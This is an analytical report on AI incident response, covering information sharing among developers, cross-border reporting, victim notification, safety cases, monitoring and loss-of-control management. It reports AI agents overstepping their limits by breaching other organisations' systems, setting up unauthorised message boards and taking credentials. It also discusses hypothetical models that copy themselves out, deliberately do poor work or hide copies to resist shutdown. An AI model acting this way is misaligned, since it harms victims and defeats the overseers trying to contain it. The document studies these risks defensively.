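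Outsiders know very little about how much the companies use it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how the companies had implemented and used it. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said the first year had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but described none and gave no figures. Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the forum could still say how many warnings members had exchanged and how many had led to a change.

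Such a channel could help developers catch problems like the unauthorised message boards. Researchers told METR that OpenAI's models had tended to set up these boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too. A short warning in May could have prompted every developer to check its shared servers, but neither METR's account nor the forum's shows whether OpenAI sent one.

The forum's membership also limits the channel's reach, because it doesn't include the many businesses that deploy agents or companies, such as Hugging Face, that agents may attack. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which was outside the agreement, systematically shared such information with other companies. The forum says it wants to bring in more developers and explore sharing with governments.

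It also warns that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem triggers a duty to report it. This is a fair concern, but exempting shared information would let a developer tell competitors about a dangerous incident without telling a regulator. The duty should depend only on how serious the incident was, so that sharing information about it adds no legal risk.

### Telling others in advance

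A warning is more useful if the sender knows what the recipient will do with it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and say little about how organisations would act together if prevention fails. Developers publish some of the conditions that would trigger a response, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability, but these mostly concern the developer's own decisions.

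Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

Suppose that in one scenario, a model copies itself to rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to switch off the computers within an hour, but the cloud company plans to wait for a court order before cutting off any paying customer. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the model running for days. The registry would reveal the conflict in time to agree on an emergency procedure.

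Mengesha suggests discouraging empty promises by linking good plans to benefits such as government contracts or access to public computing resources. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The paper draws on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, where organisations agree beforehand on whom to notify and what each alert level means.

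The proposal is untested, and companies have reasons to resist it. A published trigger limits what managers can do later, and a badly chosen one may cause an expensive false alarm. Each company also pays for its own preparations, while most of the benefits go to others. Mengesha recognises these problems and thinks openness about plans could help even without binding commitments. A plan also works only if somebody notices the trigger. OpenAI could have filed an excellent plan for an agent attacking another company and still not used it for nine days, because it didn't know the agents were its own.

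### Incidents that cross borders

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal involved an American company's agent and a foreign government's website. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* offers an eight-check test for when an incident should go to other governments. The table roughly applies the test to the Medicare case.

| Check | Likely answer for the Medicare breach |
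|---|---|
| Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| Is it outside the test's scope, as military uses are? | No |
| Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of developer control? | Arguably loss of control |
| Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, given the other breaches by OpenAI's agents |
| How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale? | Low, on OpenAI's account |
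| Does containing it require countries to work together? | Yes, to find any related breaches in OpenAI's logs |
| Does irreversible harm extend beyond the country affected? | None known |
| If it was a near miss, does it reveal a risk that others share? | It did more than nearly happen, but the risk is shared |

A "yes" on the third check means telling other governments at once, without waiting for anyone to confirm harm. On this reading, OpenAI should have contacted Australia as soon as it had documented the breach, about four weeks earlier than it did.

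Gomez and Machado compared their test with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and found several ways such laws can miss incidents. A developer that detects the theft of its model may never learn how the thief uses it, so a rule that requires confirmed harm will trigger too late. Rules about single incidents miss harm that appears only across many small events, such as mass manipulation. Legal tests such as "infringement of fundamental rights" are hard to apply under time pressure, so officials should choose measurable substitutes beforehand. Some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists found them.

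Governments would also need a way to share what they know. At an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The European Commission and 22 countries joined the meeting. Under the proposal, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then test how to collect and exchange it securely before considering anything larger. Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses.

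Starting with a few willing countries is sensible, since different bodies don't even define an incident the same way. Wong compared the idea with aviation, but aviation rules go further than sharing reports. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer have a right to take part. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, with American officials helping it get OpenAI's logs. Singapore's pilot would not create such rights, so a country whose systems an AI agent had entered would still depend on what a foreign company chose to send.

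### What victims are told

Organisations attacked by AI agents are in a similar position. Parnes complains that the American agencies' guidance neglects victims. That complaint also applies to investigations, because a voluntary practice gives victims no right to see evidence.

Hugging Face was large enough to hire its own investigators and well known enough to attract outside ones. Other victims received less attention. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The agents took over a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to reach the internet. METR's agreement did not let it assess whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so other victims had to rely on OpenAI's account or their own logs.

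The NTSB must, where practicable, brief the families of people killed in a crash before it briefs the press. An investigator of AI incidents could have a similar duty to organisations whose systems an agent entered. Within days, it would give each organisation the part of the agent's log that concerns its systems, a list of any credentials the agent took, and the name of someone who can answer questions. That is enough for the organisation to change its passwords and check what the agent copied, and the investigator can provide it before knowing why the agent did it.

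## How much risk does incident response remove?

Most incident response, including warning victims quickly, helps only if some of the harm is still to come. The argument for counting response as a safety control, alongside training and testing, is that much of the harm from AI builds up over time, as it did with the retailer's late refunds.

Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions an hour, and staff need 48 hours to notice and two more to stop it. Stopping it as soon as they notice would prevent 4% of the 5,000 harmful actions, while noticing in half the time would prevent 48%.

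A faster response prevents a larger share of the harm when the harm spreads. If the agent kept starting copies of itself, so that the number of harmful actions per hour doubled every six hours, halving the time to detect would prevent about 94% of them, and instant containment would prevent about 21%. A faster response helps much less when the damage comes early. An agent that copies a customer database in its first ten minutes has done most of its harm whether staff notice after 24 hours or 48.

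### When a faster response doesn't help

Incident response works fully only when harm builds up gradually and people can see it, stop the system, and repair the damage. Each of these conditions fails in some kinds of incident.

| Condition | Incident that breaks it | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up gradually | An agent sends a company's reserves to a fraudster in one payment | Approval before large payments |
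| Someone can see the harm | A model deliberately does slightly poor work on thousands of research tasks | Tasks with known answers, mixed in with the real ones |
| The system can still be stopped | A thief runs a stolen model, or a criminal runs an open-weight one | Protection of the weights; stronger defences at likely targets |
| The damage can be repaired | An AI system ranks an emergency call last, and the caller dies | Human review of the ranking |

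The last condition matters less than the others, because stopping the emergency system still protects the next caller. If any of the other three fails completely, a response team can do very little.

The overall benefit therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from incidents that unfold gradually. Suppose half of a company's expected harm comes from gradual incidents like the one above, and half from sudden ones that are over before anyone can react. Halving the time to detect then reduces the harm from gradual incidents by 48%, but the total by only 24%. If rare, sudden disasters make up 95% of the expected harm, the total falls by only 2.4%, and most of the risk remains even if the team handles almost every incident well.

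Harm is hard to detect even for a company that is looking for it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. It missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

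Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the method well. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four.

### Response time in a safety case

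A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The case's main claim is that safeguards keep the added risk below a set threshold.

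To support the claim, the developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long it takes them. It then estimates the risk with a model that amounts to this:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

Safeguards make people less likely to succeed in causing harm because getting past them takes time. Suppose a novice needs 20 days of answers from the assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and another 60 days to get past the safeguards. Reaching that chance now takes 80 days, and many people will give up before then. The risk the assistant adds is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected if it did not exist.

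Response time matters because safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people are trying to break them. The developer keeps testing, and if the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because a novice's attempt takes weeks or months to carry out.

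Incident response therefore keeps risk below the threshold only if the developer can detect and correct a problem in less time than the risk takes to pass it. In the simulation, a developer that needs one month for the repair has two months to notice the problem. If a jailbreak stayed hidden as long as Anthropic's January incident did, the risk would pass the threshold before the repair could begin.

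Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its one-month limit is arbitrary. They doubt that a developer could respond in time to harms that unfold quickly, and they leave those harms for future work. This excludes many agent incidents, in which a developer may have only a few hours to respond.

The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. A company can identify its contractors more easily than the general public, so the danger was probably smaller than one would expect from 133 million unfiltered chats. But a promise to repair safeguards within a month provides little assurance if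 they can stay off for eleven months.

### What developers promise

Developers' published policies cover when to release a model in more detail than how fast to repair one. According to Mengesha, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to halt or withhold deployment if a model lacks the required safeguards, and they name who decides. Mengesha found no explicit triggers or response procedures for several less clear-cut cases, such as a model that copies itself outside the company but fails to improve itself further, or psychological harm that emerges slowly among vulnerable users.

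OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts sets a deadline for pausing an agent, but correcting the model can take much longer. Anthropic attributed its July disclosures partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had already described both faults in documents about earlier models. A developer can retrain a filter in days, but a tendency learned in training may persist in the next model.

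Companies can also withdraw their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when nobody knows what the next incident will look like, but a safety case that relies on the developer restricting access within a month needs a commitment that the developer can't drop when it has to act.

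### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For both reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company, it concludes that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. If the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

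The report describes monitoring that reviews activity afterwards and measures that block actions beforehand. Only the blocking measures can prevent an irreversible act, so monitoring removes less of the risk from the worst cases than from reversible ones.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different main reason. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

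The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, which makes the review's criticism more credible. Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change before publication.

Monitoring and response may now account for only a small part of the protection against catastrophe. They would have to provide more of that protection as models become more capable, because the models' limitations would protect people less. Yet frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

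### When control is costly or impossible to regain

A system is hardest to stop when it has spread widely or resists shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 don't fit this description, because both companies could still shut their models down.

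Gruetzemacher divides the extremely harmful cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, or a society might become so dependent on AI that its members can't agree to switch it off. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

Accidents call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They are quick to reset, and if one fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversary, the authorities would take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The table gives examples at three levels of severity.

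| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating the system, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches; required human approval |
| 1 | Cutting networks and computing power across many sites | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

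Containing an adversary would not be enough, because it might have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and laptops that could restart when the networks came back. Responders would have to remove the copies or replace the equipment before lifting the restrictions.

The most severe measures would themselves do enormous damage. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would require extremely strong evidence before anyone ordered one. As a rough rule, a measure is justified when the incident threatens to cause at least as much damage as the measure would.

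The main argument for resilience is that it makes shutdowns less costly, so officials can act earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose shutting down a region's networks would cost $50 billion, and an uncontained incident would cost $1 trillion. If the shutdown is sure to work, it is worth ordering when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 5%. If reserves of food, medicine and power reduced the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, that threshold would fall to 1%.

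Incident response can't help in impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher would try to turn them into costly ones beforehand. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless computers under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power plants could have physical shut-off switches that no software can override. Gruetzemacher argues that this work can begin now, without slowing AI development or solving alignment first, and that strong defences could deter an AI system from trying to take control.

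Deterrence is the weakest part of the argument. It would work only on an AI system that weighed its chances of success and was willing to wait, and Gruetzemacher accepts that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks. The case for reserves and physical switches is much stronger, because they would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, as the paper acknowledges. This is a large gap, because officials would need to know whether they faced an accident or an adversary before choosing a response, and a circuit breaker needs a measurable trigger. If a society became dependent on AI gradually over twenty years, there might never be a change sudden enough to trip a circuit breaker.

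### Does confidence in response lead to riskier releases?

A company that trusts its response team may release a model that it would otherwise hold back, and even a modest change like this could cancel the benefit. The company whose faster detection reduced its expected harm by 24% would return to its original level of harm if it then released enough riskier agents to have 32% more incidents of every kind. It would also have about a third more harm from the sudden incidents that its team can't do anything about.

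The safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a company might rely on incident response more responsibly. It uses the one-month response time to help justify releasing a model with imperfect safeguards, but it also states the level of risk at which the developer must act. Outsiders can check both numbers, but they would have nothing to check if the company based its confidence on a few incidents that went well.

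In reply to the objection, Mengesha argues that prevention should still come first for the gravest risks, but that even 99% reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure. A society that can't respond has nothing to fall back on when prevention fails. Mengesha also expects companies to invest too little in response, because most of the benefit goes to others. If so, lacking a well-funded response team is a more common problem than being overconfident in one.

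There is little evidence on how companies behave. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. So a failed response can make a company more cautious, at least for a while, but we can't tell from this what a long run of successes would do. Competition may well matter more than confidence. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of ability without them.

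The objection is a good reason to limit how much a company can rely on response when deciding on a release. The company could count only response times its staff have achieved in unannounced drills, and assume that response won't reduce sudden or irreversible harms. The deployment limits based on response capacity would serve the same purpose.

### What evidence exists

Most of the direct evidence concerns single steps of a response. The laboratory tests of self-repairing agents and retrained filters, and OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update, show that containment and repair can work once somebody has noticed the problem. They don't measure how much a response team reduces total harm.

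The response delays measured in 2026 don't show how much risk incident response removes. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after their first commands, but nobody knows what the agents would have done next. The harm that a response prevents never happens, so investigators can only estimate it.

A large deployer could get a better estimate by running an experiment. The hypothetical company with 100,000 agents has about 50 real incidents a day. It could randomly assign half of its agents to faster monitoring and leave the rest unchanged. After 30 days, each half would have about 750 incidents, which is probably enough to show whether faster monitoring reduced the number of harmful actions per incident.

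Catastrophes are too rare for such an experiment, but a company can test how its staff would handle the early stages of one. It could have a harmless agent imitate an escape attempt without warning the people on call, and record how long they take to notice and stop it. An outside group could run the same test at several companies. At least four developers have already accepted a similar kind of outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents they use internally.
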